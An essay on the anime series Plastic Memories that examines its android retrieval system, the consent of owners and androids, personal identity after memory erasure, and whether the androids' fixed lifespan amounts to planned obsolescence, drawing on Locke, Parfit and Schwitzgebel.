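# Plastic Memories: androids with fixed lifespans and the ethics of retrieval

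## The series, its androids and the rules of retrieval

*Plastic Memories* is a Japanese animated television series about a company that makes androids with a fixed lifespan and the employees who collect them shortly before that lifespan ends. Naotaka Hayashi created and wrote the series, Yoshiyuki Fujiwara directed it, and the studio Doga Kobo produced it. It ran for thirteen 24-minute episodes from April 5 to June 28, 2015. Anime News Network's *Plastic Memories (TV)* lists the start date as April 4 because the first episode aired at 12:30 a.m., which Japanese stations count as part of the previous evening.

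The androids have feelings and memories, and many of their owners treat them as family. Retrieving one means switching it off and erasing everything it remembers. Much of the series is office comedy and the second half is largely a love story, but the job keeps raising awkward questions about whose consent counts and what the erasure destroys. The answers depend a good deal on the rules of the fictional world, and Hayashi explains only some of those rules.

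Hayashi was already known for science fiction when he joined the project. *Plastic Memories Anime's 1st Promo Hints at Bittersweet Romance*, a news item by Nelkin from before the broadcast, lists his earlier credits as the time-travel story *Steins;Gate*, *Robotics;Notes* and *Chaos;Head*. He had also written romance before, scripting video adaptations of the *Memories Off* romance games, according to Anime News Network's *Naotaka HAYASHI (screenwriter)*. A spin-off manga with a supporting character as its heroine ran from 2015 to 2016, and the developer 5pb. released a PlayStation Vita game in October 2016.

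Eighteen-year-old Tsukasa Mizugaki fails his college entrance exams because of medical problems and gets a job through his father's connections at SAI Corporation, which makes the androids and calls them Giftias. He joins Terminal Service One, one of the offices that collect Giftias near the end of their lifespans, without knowing what the office does. His partner is Isla, a veteran Giftia who has done little for years except serve tea. They collect Nina, a child Giftia, from the old woman who is raising her as a granddaughter. They then try to collect Marcia, who is bringing up an orphaned boy, but the job goes badly wrong. Soon afterwards Tsukasa learns that Isla herself has about 1,000 hours left. He turns down the offer of a new partner and later tells her that he loves her. She refuses him but changes her mind after some time apart, and they go on working together almost to the end.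 On her last evening he shuts her down himself on a Ferris wheel, with a kiss. Nine months later he returns from a training course and meets his next Giftia partner.

### The Giftia and its 81,920 hours

Androids are common in the near-future city where the story takes place, and the Giftia is the most humanlike model on sale. Its personality comes from a "synthetic soul", a technology that only SAI has and that the series never explains. In *Plastic Memories Sub.Blu-Ray 1*, a review of the first seven episodes, Martin described the idea as a hand-wave but forgave it because Hayashi was more interested in living with advanced technology than in the technology itself. The series is hardly clearer about the Giftia's body. In the first episode, Isla eats and drinks, needs a toilet, and falls from a tall building without harm. Readers commenting under Random Curiosity's *「はじめてのパートナー」 (Hajimete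 no Pātonā)*, a blog review of that episode, could not settle whether they were watching robots or synthetic humans.

Giftias in the series fill many roles, including a couple's grown-up "son", an elder sister, a foster father, a mafia boss's bodyguard and half of Terminal Service's field staff. People raised by Giftias are called "android children". The reviewer at Random Curiosity noted that the short lifespan makes every Giftia a child in actual age. Edward, the grown-up son whom the office collects in the first episode, is about as old as little Nina.

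A Giftia lasts at most 81,920 hours. The arithmetic is short:

81,920 hours = 10 × 8,192 hours = 10 × 2¹³ hours

81,920 ÷ 24 ≈ 3,413 days ≈ 9 years and 4 months

The characters also count in hours. The audience first learns in episode 2 that Isla has under 2,000 hours left, or at most 83 days. The 1,000 hours Tsukasa hears about in episode 6 are just under six weeks.

The limit applies to the mind, but the body starts to fail earlier. Isla trains in the office's testing room to keep up her strength and coordination, but in episode 2 a veteran colleague tells Tsukasa that the training is pointless, because a Giftia's physical abilities decline steadily and nobody can repair them. Ekens compared the condition to Alzheimer's disease in *Plastic Memories Episodes 1-2* and expected Isla to lose her memories and identity gradually. Later episodes do not show this. Isla grows clumsier and needs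 more and more maintenance, yet on her last day she reads over her diary and leaves letters for her colleagues. A Giftia at the end of her time can understand what is about to happen to her, which matters for every question about her consent.

The reason a Giftia lasts only nine years is much less certain. The official synopsis, as Nelkin reported it, gave the cause as "problems in technology", without further detail. According to the fan-written Plastic Memories Wiki, failed attempts to overwrite old information eventually corrupt the Giftia's programming. That sounds plausible for a machine with a full memory, but the official synopsis does not include this explanation, so it is safer to treat it as a fan theory. Ekens could not tell from the opening episodes whether the limit was technical or the company had imposed it.

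### A retrieval, step by step

Terminal Service sends out its staff in pairs. The marksman, always a Giftia, carries out the retrieval, and the spotter, always a human, supervises. The titles come from sniper teams. In practice, the marksman's job includes talking to the owner. Tsukasa steps outside the spotter's role in episode 2 when he takes over that part from Isla and starts writing himself a manual for it. At Terminal Service One, partners must also share quarters in the company dormitory. Marksmen have the same 81,920-hour lifespan as the Giftias they retrieve, so one who stays in the job long enough will eventually be retrieved too.

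The pair first visits the owner before the Giftia's final date. Some families, like Edward's, have already agreed to the retrieval, and the visit is a farewell. Other owners refuse to let the team in. Nina's owner, Chizu Shirohana, repeatedly turns the team away while Isla tries to win her over with increasingly elaborate snacks to go with tea. Silverman (2015), in *The Spring 2015 Anime Preview Guide*, thought this running joke was out of place in a visit to take away a woman's granddaughter. In the same episode, another owner and Giftia run away.

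The staff then negotiate with the owner, acting as both salespeople and grief counsellors. Tsukasa offers Chizu a 30 per cent discount on an OS replacement, which would let her keep Nina's body with a new operating system and personality. Chizu is not interested. She gives way only after Isla has talked to Nina and Chizu has overheard Nina agree to go so as not to be a burden.

Talking to the Giftia in this way is a custom of this one office, not company policy. *Terminal Service One*, on the fan-written Plastic Memories Wiki, says that Isla introduced the office's attention to the feelings of both owner and Giftia, and that SAI dislikes the cost. Reviewers of the broadcast noticed the same pressure. Ekens, in *Plastic Memories Episode 4*, wrote of a company pushing its retrievers to skimp on aftercare, and the reviewer in Random Curiosity's *「うまく笑えなくて」 (Umaku Waraenakute)* suspected that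 the office's section chief was faking incompetence to give his staff more time with their clients. The gentle retrievals that fill the series are therefore probably not typical of SAI, and other offices may well be brisker, though the audience sees little of them.

Once the owner agrees, he or she signs a retrieval agreement. Only the owner's signature counts, even when the owner is a schoolboy. Marcia's owner is Souta, the orphan she is raising, and the team needs his signature before it can take away his only guardian. In Isla's case, Tsukasa gets the form from his boss, Kazuki Kuwanomi. As a personal courtesy, he shows it to Isla before he signs, and she approves.

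The owner also has to be present at the shutdown. Martin reported that this is for privacy, since a Giftia may hold personal information about the owner, who is there to make sure it stays secure. The precaution is sensible, because a household Giftia has spent up to nine years listening to the family. For the company, the procedure is the secure disposal of a device full of customer data. But the rule also forces owners to watch, and Martin observed that for some of them this amounts to seeing a relative put down.

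The marksman wears a ring that quietly deactivates the Giftia. Isla hands this ring to Tsukasa on the Ferris wheel because she wants him to be the one to use it. To Silverman, the Giftias in the first episode looked as if someone were putting them to sleep, a phrase also used for euthanizing pets. The retrieval erases the Giftia's memories, and the team takes the body away by car.

### When the date passes

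For the first three episodes, the audience has only SAI's word that retrieval is necessary. Tsukasa learns on his first day that a Giftia's memory and personality break down after 81,920 hours, but nobody shows him or the viewer what that looks like. Some viewers were suspicious, including the reviewer at Random Curiosity, who wrote in the comments that much depended on how far one trusted SAI about the lifespan, and that he was not inclined to trust corporations without evidence.

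The evidence in episodes 4 and 5 supports the company. A Giftia past her date can lose her memories and personality while her body keeps moving. SAI calls a Giftia in this state a Wanderer. She no longer recognizes her owner, acts on instinct and may attack anyone nearby. According to the Plastic Memories Wiki, Wanderers also become much stronger and faster because the limits built into their bodies fail. The series includes two cases. Michiru Kinushima, the colleague who trains Tsukasa, tried to keep her foster father from retrieval, and he became a Wanderer and maimed Kazuki, who had come to collect him. The other Wanderer, Marcia, injures Isla and begins to strangle Souta.

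Two cases show that the danger is real, but not how common it is. Fans write that an expired Giftia "could" become a Wanderer, so some may just stop. Nobody in the story says how often it happens. The frequency matters because a family might reasonably accept a small risk of violence for its last hours with a Giftia, but not a near certainty of it.

There are two ways of stopping a Wanderer. Terminal Service's staff have a gun-like device that crashes all of a Giftia's functions at once. R. Security, a private firm, uses ordinary force, and its men shot down Michiru's father. When Marcia disappears in episode 5, a man named Godou hears of the case from the head of Terminal Service One and calls in R. Security, according to *The Promise I Wanted to Keep*, the official American summary of the episode from Plastic Memories USA. Kazuki then orders her staff to reach Marcia before R. Security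 can destroy her. Both methods end the Giftia, so Kazuki is only trying to change how Marcia's life ends.

In the episodes, the staff try to collect Giftias before their service life ends, although the official synopsis misleadingly describes the department as collecting those that "have gone past their service life". Families therefore give up a Giftia who is still herself, and some lose hours or days they could have had with her.

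### What Hayashi leaves open

Some of the gaps are in the plot. In episode 4 the office warns its staff about criminals who pose as Terminal Service employees, take Giftias and sell them, and one of these men abducts Marcia. After Marcia had become a Wanderer and Tsukasa had shot her with the crash device, Ekens still asked in *Plastic Memories Episode 5* why anyone would pay for an android with a day or two left. Martin felt that the black market never got the development it needed. Random Curiosity's *「いつかまた巡り会えますように」 (Itsuka Mata Meguriaemasu Yō Ni)* points out that the finale contains nothing about what becomes of Isla's body or about the future of Terminal Service within SAI.

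The legal position of the owners is a more serious omission. They buy a Giftia, but the company takes it back on a fixed schedule, and Silverman thought "lease" might be the better word. One commenter at Random Curiosity asked why SAI collects signatures in the last few days instead of putting the agreement in the purchase contract nine years earlier. No character explains this. The signature is a formality if the customer has already agreed to give the Giftia back. Otherwise, an owner ought to be able to refuse, though it is hard to see what refusing would achieve. In episode 8 an owner goes into hiding with his Giftia, and Terminal Service sends people to find them.

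## Nina, Marcia and Michiru's father: consent and the timing of retrieval

Refusing to sign cannot keep a Giftia alive, so the family is only deciding how the Giftia's life ends and who is nearby. Three families in the first five episodes face this decision, and only Nina's retrieval goes to plan.

Nina is friendlier to the retrieval team than Chizu, the old woman who has raised her. According to TV Tropes' *Plastic Memories*, a fan-written guide to the show's plot devices, Nina persuades Chizu to let Isla use the shower after Isla falls into the garden bed. Nina agrees to go because she thinks it would hurt Chizu more to watch her lose her personality than to part now. Chizu overhears this and realizes she has never considered what Nina wanted. Nina breaks down in tears at the retrieval. Tsukasa apologizes to Chizu afterwards, and she thanks him.

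This is about as good a retrieval as SAI's rules permit. Nina's agreement has no legal force, though, and it changes the outcome only because Chizu happens to be listening. If Nina had asked to stay, Isla would have lost her best argument, but Chizu could still have signed.

### Marcia's last day

Souta, the orphan Marcia is raising, is ready to sign at once. He lost his parents three years earlier and, as Ekens described him, has retreated into believing that his memories of them are lies. He tells the team that Marcia is just a Giftia and that Giftias cannot be trusted to tell the truth. Tsukasa leaves without the signature and tries to reconcile the two first. Marcia finds a family recipe among the photo albums, and the team helps her recreate Souta's birthday cake from three years before. He recognizes it and apologizes to her in tears.

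On the day before the retrieval, a black-market retriever visits Souta, claiming to be the team's replacement, then ambushes Marcia on her way home. In Ekens's reading, the thieves lost control of her while rushing to escape R. Security. The staff find the retriever unconscious and Marcia already a Wanderer. She injures Isla and carries Souta to a rooftop, where Tsukasa almost calms her. When Souta wakes and says her name, she begins to strangle him, and Tsukasa fires the crash device.

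Tsukasa later goes to apologize to Souta. Ekens, in *Plastic Memories Episode 6*, called the scene the best moment of a poor episode. The Plastic Memories Wiki's *Welcome Home the Both of Us* quotes Souta's reproach: "You promised me, remember? That you'd bring Marcia back to me!"

How far anyone can trust SAI's date depends partly on exactly when Marcia collapsed. According to Plastic Memories USA, she has 24 hours left when the search begins, and the staff discover the next day that she has turned. Neither that summary nor Ekens's review gives the hour, so she may have collapsed shortly before her official limit or shortly after it. Fans generally describe Giftias as turning once their time runs out, which suggests that she collapsed after the limit, but they are describing Giftias in general rather than her case.

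Marcia's expiry date was right to within about a day, whether she collapsed before or after it. If she collapsed before it, the 81,920 hours are only an estimate, and an office that waits for the last day risks arriving too late. If she collapsed after it, it cannot have been by much, so a family that keeps an android even one evening too long is in real danger. This is only one case, however, and the abduction may have hastened her collapse.

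### Michiru's father

Michiru, who is seventeen in the series, was about fourteen when her Giftia foster father reached the end of his lifespan. TV Tropes' *Characters / Plastic Memories* says that she tried to run away with him to stop Kazuki and Isla from collecting him. According to Ekens, Kazuki reached him when he was about to become a Wanderer, but a squad of armed R. Security agents interrupted her. They provoked him into attacking Kazuki, the nearest person, and shot him dead in front of his daughter. Kazuki now has a prosthetic left leg.

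Ekens drew the moral from this that treating people like threats turns them into threats. That fits the father better than Marcia, who went for Souta's throat even though Tsukasa had approached her gently. The father was past his 81,920 hours, according to Ekens's review of episode 4, but still only "on the brink" when Kazuki found him. Giftias can apparently go a little past the limit before their minds fail, though Ekens gives no figure.

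Ekens discusses at length what Michiru and Kazuki wanted, but not what the father wanted. In the other two families, the owner signs, but the Giftia at least expresses a view. It is doubtful whether Souta's signature should count. Random Curiosity's *I Just Don't Know How to Smile* questioned whether minors should be signing anything, and a commenter there was uneasy that a child's only carer was a Giftia. The commenter gave Souta's age as eight, and Ekens gave it as ten. Either is young to authorize a guardian's retrieval, and Souta was willing to do it in anger.

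Owners lose something in a retrieval, so it makes sense to ask for their agreement. But in medicine a relative normally decides for a patient who is too young or too ill to decide, and many Giftias are neither. Edward, the son in episode 1, looks and behaves like an adult. Even Nina, who might be treated as a child, saw the situation more clearly than Chizu did. An obvious reform would be to require two signatures, the owner's to give up the Giftia and the Giftia's to accept her own end, though hers would mean little unless she could also refuse.

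### A being made to please

A deeper problem with asking the Giftia is that SAI sells Giftias as companions, and if it builds them to put their owners first, Nina's "yes" may just be a result of that design. In the comments under Random Curiosity's *The First Partner*, the reviewer granted that using artificial intelligence looks very much like manufacturing slaves. He distinguished the two because makers program obedience into androids and do not have to force it on them, though it is hard to see why that should be better.

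The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, argues that it is not better at all. His main example is Klara, the android companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make her girl's life even modestly better. Klara is content, and he thinks nobody should build her. He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. By a person he means anything with moral standing similar to a human being's. The argument itself is short:

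1. Safe and aligned systems cannot reject their designers' values or rebel against oppression.
2. Any system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no system with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

The first premise more or less follows from the definitions, if they are read fairly strictly. Schwitzgebel bases the second on self-respect. He reasons that everybody agrees it is bad to overlook other people's moral worth, and that it would be odd to make an exception for oneself. He admits that a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering, will probably not accept this. For everyone else, he offers the example of a cow in one of Douglas Adams's comic novels that wants to be eaten, recommends parts of its body to the diners and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Although the cow clearly consents, most readers will not find its consent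 reassuring.

Nina is not much like the cow, because she cries and so seems to know what she is losing. Schwitzgebel also accepts some sacrifices. He thinks it probably admirable for a soldier to fall on a grenade to save a child, but a mistake to die to save the child's left hand or to spare a comrade a 5 per cent risk of death. By this standard, somebody with plenty of self-respect could make Nina's sacrifice, since she gives up a few days at most and spares Chizu the sight of a granddaughter who no longer knows her and may attack her.

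Nina's answer to worse terms would be more revealing. Suppose Chizu had grown tired of her after four years, and Nina had agreed just as sweetly to go then. That would be Klara's kind of consent, but nobody asks Nina about such a case. Martin noted that most Giftias worry more about troubling their owners than about losing their identities and memories. Nina's unselfishness alone wouldn't show that she was made that way, but when nearly every Giftia has the same priorities, manufacturing is the most likely explanation.

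Isla fears her own retrieval, so the Giftias' design does not rule out such fear. A Random Curiosity reader suspected a malfunction or trauma, which seems to assume that a healthy Giftia would not mind being retrieved.

In earlier work with Mara Garza, Schwitzgebel also argued that a human soldier's choice carries weight because the soldier had, or should have had, a long childhood to explore values and reject some of them. An artificial person would need something similar before committing to self-sacrifice. Nina's whole life is shorter than a human childhood, and she spent much of it as somebody's granddaughter.

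Still, concern for one's family is a very common human reason for accepting death. Dying people often say they do not want to be a burden, and their relatives do not usually conclude that they are incapable of deciding. People do not fully choose this concern, because evolution and upbringing instil it in them, much as SAI may have instilled it in Nina.

One difference is that SAI benefits when a Giftia goes quietly. Doctors are also wary when human patients give Nina's reason, because they may have picked it up from exhausted relatives. That worry does not apply to Nina, whose only relative was fighting to keep her. Her consent is probably good enough for giving up her last few days, but it would not be good enough for giving up years.

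On his philosophy blog, Pruss (2026) makes a Kantian argument which implies that SAI would be wrong to make Giftias even if every one of them agreed freely. He argues that making a person for a purpose treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for them to live a free life. This is an objection to building Nina, but Terminal Service has to deal with her now that she exists and is nearly out of time.

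### Euthanasia and the case for going early

One reason for collecting Giftias before their date is to keep other people safe. The two Wanderers caused Kazuki to lose a leg, put Isla into maintenance for days and nearly killed Souta. Another is mercy to the Giftia. According to TV Tropes, Michiru, who has seen it happen, implies that becoming a Wanderer is worse than death. Collecting a Giftia in time also matters to the family. Chizu said goodbye to a Nina who still knew her, while Souta spent his last minutes with Marcia, by then a Wanderer, on the rooftop.

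The reviewer at Random Curiosity wrote after the first episode that the story evoked euthanasia more than anything to do with androids. The comparison is useful if we distinguish three kinds of euthanasia. In voluntary euthanasia, a patient who understands the situation asks to die. In non-voluntary euthanasia, the patient cannot decide, perhaps because of advanced dementia, and someone else decides. Killing a patient who can decide and does not want to die is involuntary euthanasia, and hardly anyone defends it.

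Nina's retrieval is close to voluntary, though her design raises some doubt. Shutting down a Wanderer is non-voluntary, but by the time Tsukasa fires at Marcia he is defending Souta, so he needs no theory of euthanasia to justify it. Retrieval is most troubling when the owner signs and nobody asks the Giftia, even though she is still able to decide. Hayashi barely shows this case, but SAI's rules allow it, and it may even be the norm outside Terminal Service One.

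Consent is therefore another reason to retrieve a Giftia early, because she can agree only while her mind is intact. People with early dementia who want an assisted death face a similar choice, since waiting gives them more good months but risks leaving them unable to ask.

The comparison fails because SAI makes every Giftia with the fault that will end her, whereas doctors do not cause their patients' dementia. Schwitzgebel imagines two parents who agree to have a child, give it a happy life until the age of nine and then kill it painlessly, so that they can spend the money on other things. The child might well prefer this life to none, but he expects his readers to agree that the parents still act wrongly. A Giftia gets nine years and four months. SAI has to argue that it cannot make her last longer, whereas the parents could let the child live.

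### How long to wait

Terminal Service's offices disagree about how long before expiration to retrieve a Giftia. Kazuki lets families keep their Giftias until the last day, but standard practice is to collect them days or weeks early, according to TV Tropes. In episode 8, a marksman from another office takes a Giftia named Derek a week before his expiration date. Retrieving Marcia a week early would have kept her out of the thief's reach, but Souta might have missed the birthday on which they made up.

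Martin called the timing a tricky balancing act, and a little arithmetic shows what is in the balance. Let *v* be the value of one more day together, *L* the cost of a collapse, and *p* the chance of a collapse on that day. Waiting pays as long as

(1 − p) × v > p × L

which is the same as p < v ÷ (v + L), or roughly v ÷ L when L is much larger than v. Take v = 1 and L = 1,000, both invented. The family should then wait while the day's risk is below about 0.1 per cent, or one collapse in a thousand such days. The table applies this to a Giftia's last week, using risks that are also invented.

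| Day of the last week | Invented risk of collapse | Expected cost (risk × 1,000) | Value of waiting (1 − cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of days 1 to 5 | 0.02% | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Day 6 | 0.08% | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Day 7 | 0.5% | 5 | −4 |

The first six days are worth about 4.2 in total, and the seventh loses nearly all of that. On these figures, keeping Derek to the end is only slightly better than collecting him a week early, and the best choice is to collect him after the sixth day. If a collapse counted as a loss of only 100, the limit would rise to about 1 per cent and the family should keep him for the whole week.

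The sum also treats every day as equal, when a birthday or a last day may be worth far more than an ordinary one. It does not separate the Giftia's own interest in another day from her family's, and it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The family and the Giftia enjoy the extra day, but much of the risk falls on neighbours and on whoever comes to collect her. Michiru wanted more time with her father, and Kazuki lost a leg as a result. A family that decides alone will tend to wait too long, and SAI will tend to come too soon because it gains nothing from the extra day.

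Terminal Service could also reduce the harm from a collapse by keeping a marksman with the family for the last few days, ready to act at the first sign of trouble. If that cut the harm from 1,000 to 100, the seventh day in the table would have an expected harm of 0.5 and be worth having. A Giftia could then refuse an early retrieval without putting her grandmother in much danger, so her refusal could count.

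The plan depends on a collapse giving some warning. Kazuki found Michiru's father on the brink, which suggests there may be some, but nobody from the office was watching when Marcia turned. Trackers would help if a Giftia went missing, but the law forbids them because it requires people to treat Giftias like humans, as Ekens noted with approval. Perhaps a Giftia could be allowed to consent to wearing one for her last week.

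Money is the more likely obstacle. According to TV Tropes, Shinya Godou, the head of SAI, already berates the office's section manager for spending far more than the other offices do. In episode 4, the staff receive seven new retrievals at once.

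## Olivia and Andie: erased memory, reused bodies and planned obsolescence

SAI also reuses Giftias' bodies to cut costs. In episode 8, Eru Miru, an engineer who maintains Giftias at Terminal Service One, meets a marksman from another office who looks exactly like her best friend Olivia. Terminal Service retrieved Olivia years ago. SAI kept her body, installed a new operating system in it and put the new Giftia, Andie, to work.

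Earlier in the episode, an owner makes much the same request when Tsukasa calls to collect her Giftia, Mirabel. She asks for an OS replacement instead, as she has several times before. Tsukasa, presumably thinking of Isla, asks whether any Giftia has recovered her old memories afterwards. According to Plastic Memories USA's *The Fireworks I’ve Never Seen*, everybody he asks tells him "No".

Andie has come to help find Derek, whose owner is hiding with him. Eru greets her with a hug and a grope, and Andie, who has never met her, slaps her. Eru later tells Andie about a carnival she and Olivia used to visit, and Andie decides to go. Eru can't face going and asks Tsukasa to take Andie instead, but he talks her into coming. According to TV Tropes, Tsukasa hopes the carnival will revive a buried memory in Andie, but she remembers nothing. That evening, Eru decides to let Olivia go and make new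 memories with Andie, because treating them as the same person would be unfair to both.

### Did Olivia die?

Eru's reason assumes there are two people to be fair to. Chizu took the same view of Nina. When Tsukasa offered to replace Nina's OS, Chizu said she would rather die than lose her only relative or see Nina turned into another person, according to TV Tropes. Mirabel's owner either disagrees that the android becomes another person or doesn't mind.

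John Locke would have sided with Eru and Chizu. In a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. On his account, someone is the same person as before because she is conscious of the earlier person's actions as her own, which most readers take to mean remembering them. Locke thought that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body with the prince's memories, the result would be the same person as the prince, responsible only for the prince's actions.

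Locke thought that having the same soul does not make someone the same person without the memories. He imagined a man whose soul had once belonged to a soldier at the siege of Troy, but who remembered nothing of it, and denied that he was the same person as the soldier. The series never explains whether an OS replacement leaves the old synthetic soul in place, but this would make no difference to Locke, because Andie remembers nothing of Olivia's life. He also concluded that someone who loses their memories beyond any possibility of recovery is still the same human being but not the same person. Tsukasa is therefore right to ask his colleagues whether erased memories can return, although they can only tell him that they know of no such case.

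Locke's account has trouble with ordinary forgetting. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with the example of an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy. As an officer, he still remembered the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy.

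Derek Parfit avoided this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by using chains of psychological connections. In his sense, two people at different times are psychologically connected if direct links hold between them, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a lasting belief or character trait. The connection is strong if there are at least half as many links as normally hold from one day to the next. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connection, so the general is continuous with the boy through the officer.

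Parfit's account gives Olivia a slightly better chance of surviving, because character counts as well as memory. If Andie had kept Olivia's jokes or her stubbornness, something of Olivia would have carried over. But an OS replacement removes the personality too, so Olivia's psychological continuity ends at her retrieval. Andie's wish to see the carnival isn't evidence against this, since Eru had just told her about it. Any skills SAI installs in every Giftia would link Andie to Olivia no more than to any other Giftia.

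People who think a person goes where her body goes give the opposite answer. Bernard Williams gave them their best example in *The Self and the Future* (1970). A man learns that someone will torture him tomorrow. He then learns that his tormentor will first erase all his memories and give him another man's. Williams thought this second piece of news should not comfort the man and would give him more to dread. Suppose Olivia had heard on her last evening that SAI planned to use her body to pursue Wanderers. If it made sense for her to be afraid for herself, then Andie is Olivia with total amnesia. In that case SAI did not kill Olivia, but what it did was hardly kinder. It took away her past and her best friend, then gave her a new name and a job with the company.

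The choice is just as uncomfortable for Mirabel's owner. She has either lost a series of companions with the same face, as Locke's and Parfit's accounts imply, or kept one companion and repeatedly had that companion's whole past erased, as the bodily account implies.

Williams's example is hard to dismiss, but some of the fear it provokes may come from imagining ordinary amnesia, in which people keep their temperament and the brain behind it. Andie kept neither Olivia's memories nor her personality. TV Tropes says, without giving a source, that the new personality comes with new hardware. If that is right, the part of Olivia that did her thinking may also be gone, and many people drawn to the bodily account would hesitate to say that she survives in the rest of her body. Olivia most likely died, and Eru is right to treat Andie as someone new.

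On this view, reusing the body does Olivia no further harm and gives Andie a life. But it hurts Eru, whom nobody warned. Hospitals ask donors or their families before reusing human organs, and the recipient does not end up looking like the donor. SAI could at least tell a Giftia's friends what it plans to do with her body, or change the body's appearance.

Tsukasa may end up in Eru's position. Hayashi's finale shows only the legs and a hand of his new partner, so it doesn't settle whether the partner is a new Giftia in Isla's body, as TV Tropes believes. In *Plastic Memories Episode 12*, Ekens called a romance with "the next person to inhabit" Isla's body the second-worst possible ending, after Isla surviving. In *Plastic Memories Episode 13*, Ekens was relieved that the series had avoided such a romance.

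### What a backup would change

The series offers no way to save a Giftia's mind. But suppose SAI had copied Olivia's memories and personality on her last evening and loaded them into her old body with a fresh synthetic soul. She would remember her life as her own, so by Locke's account she would be the same person. Parfit discussed a machine that destroys a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He concluded that this was about as good as ordinary survival, and he would presumably say the same of restoring Olivia. The bodily account mostly supports this view too, because her body is the same. It would count against her survival only if SAI put the copy into a different body.

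With a backup, SAI could also make two Olivias. They would be two different people from then on, so they could not both be her. Parfit's response was that psychological continuity matters rather than identity, and each of them would be fully continuous with the original Olivia.

Losing one Giftia might seem less serious if copies are possible. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, consider this as an objection to giving AI systems rights. They reply that some possible AI systems would be as unique and fragile as human beings, which describes the Giftias well. But they accept that copies can make a difference. If one being splits into five, each with the original's full memories, and one of the five dies ten minutes later, they think that death is less of a tragedy than the death of a being who never split.

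The dead copy in that example had only ten minutes of life that the others did not share. A backup's age would matter for the same reason. Olivia would lose a few hours if she were restored from a copy made on her last evening, but a copy made five years earlier might not know Eru at all.

If the Plastic Memories Wiki is right that a Giftia's mind fails because she can no longer overwrite old information properly, a complete copy would also reproduce the fault, so SAI would have to leave some memories out. Parfit's account handles this loss better than Locke's because it treats psychological connection as a matter of degree. Losing half of everything overnight would put Olivia near the border Parfit drew, and he didn't think any deeper fact settled which side she was on. Losing only her first three years would be much less serious, since almost all humans forget theirs and nobody thinks they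 died as a result.

### Did SAI choose the limit?

If SAI could prevent these deaths and chooses not to, its position is far worse. Planned obsolescence means designing a product to fail or become outdated sooner than necessary, so that customers buy again. In the 1920s, for example, the Phoebus cartel of light-bulb manufacturers agreed to limit household bulbs to 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted longer. Anyone accusing SAI of the same practice would have to show that it chose the 81,920-hour lifespan when it could have offered a longer one, and that it profits from the difference.

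The best evidence that SAI did not choose the limit is the official synopsis that Nelkin reported in October 2014, which briefly mentions technical problems. Andrew Osmond, writing for the blog All the Anime, left open whether the cause was natural or a "cynical corporate decree", but thought the Japanese synopsis pointed to a natural cause. But the synopsis is promotional copy and not reliable in every detail. Ekens found the cause ambiguous, but had called it "a technological limitation" earlier in the same review.

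The limit looks more like a timer than the result of wear. Things seldom wear out on schedule, and people born on the same day can die decades apart. Marcia broke down within about a day of her date after more than 3,400 days, an error of roughly 0.03 per cent. The limit is also exactly ten times a power of two, and powers of two are more common in engineering than in nature.

The fixed lifespan could also come from a fixed amount of memory. A Giftia who records her experience at a steady rate would fill it at a predictable hour, much as the wiki's theory suggests. That would be a real technical limit, though someone at SAI would still have chosen how much memory to install. Marcia is also only one case.

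It is even harder to tell whether SAI could do better, though it has had time to try. Yasutaka Hanada has worked at Terminal Service One for ten years. If the office was already collecting Giftias at the end of the same nine-year lifespan when he joined, SAI has been selling them for at least nineteen years.

The characters' statements about bodies are inconsistent. Ekens understood from the opening episodes that the body fails after about ten years, and Hanada tells Tsukasa that nothing can be done about Isla's physical decline. Yet Olivia's body is fit enough for Andie to work as a marksman. Mirabel's body must be older still. If each personality had its full time, her body would be nearly nineteen years old after one earlier replacement and twenty-eight after two. If SAI can restore an old body to working order for a new personality, it is unclear why it can't do so for Isla. New hardware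 might explain the difference, but not why Isla doesn't get any. Hayashi gives no answer. SAI can hardly attribute the limit to the body when it keeps putting new personalities into old ones.

SAI benefits from the Giftias' fixed lifespan because it can offer OS replacements to grieving owners and reuse the bodies it retrieves. But it also has to run Terminal Service, hire R. Security and deal with Wanderers, all of which would be less necessary if Giftias lived longer.

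A longer-lived Giftia should also fetch a higher price, since rational customers pay for the service they expect from a product. But the economist Jeremy Bulow showed in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986) that a monopolist can still do better with products that wear out too soon, because durable ones stay in use and compete with whatever it sells later. SAI alone has the synthetic soul, so it has this motive. The motive is weaker if a Giftia is really on lease, as Silverman suspected, because a company that rents out its products keeps the benefit of making them last.

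Profit does not prove intent, since tyre manufacturers also gain when tyres wear out. The series does not prove the charge of planned obsolescence, and the official synopsis makes it more likely false than true. A weaker charge, that SAI has little reason to hurry in looking for a cure, is easier to believe. In her first review, Ekens hoped the series would address the dilemma of a corporation that creates and controls sentient beings, but by her review *Plastic Memories Episode 9* she had given up on the series as science fiction.

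### Selling someone who will last nine years

If the synopsis is right that SAI cannot make a Giftia last longer, the company has a respectable defence. Nina had nine years with a grandmother who adored her, and the only alternative was never existing. A short good life is better than none, so she has no grounds for complaint.

Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss an argument of this kind, which they call existential debt. In their example, a robot costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain, and after two years its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The owner tells the robot it should be grateful for the time it has had. Some people similarly defend eating humanely raised beef by arguing that the steer had a happy life and the rancher would not have raised it except for meat.

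Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about the steer, but they reject the argument when it is applied to an AI system with human-level intelligence and feelings. They compare the robot's owner to Ana and Vijay, a couple who kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. Ana and Vijay are an earlier version of the parents in Schwitzgebel's 2025 paper. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that parents are responsible for the child they have, and that whatever he owes them for his existence does not entitle them to kill him.

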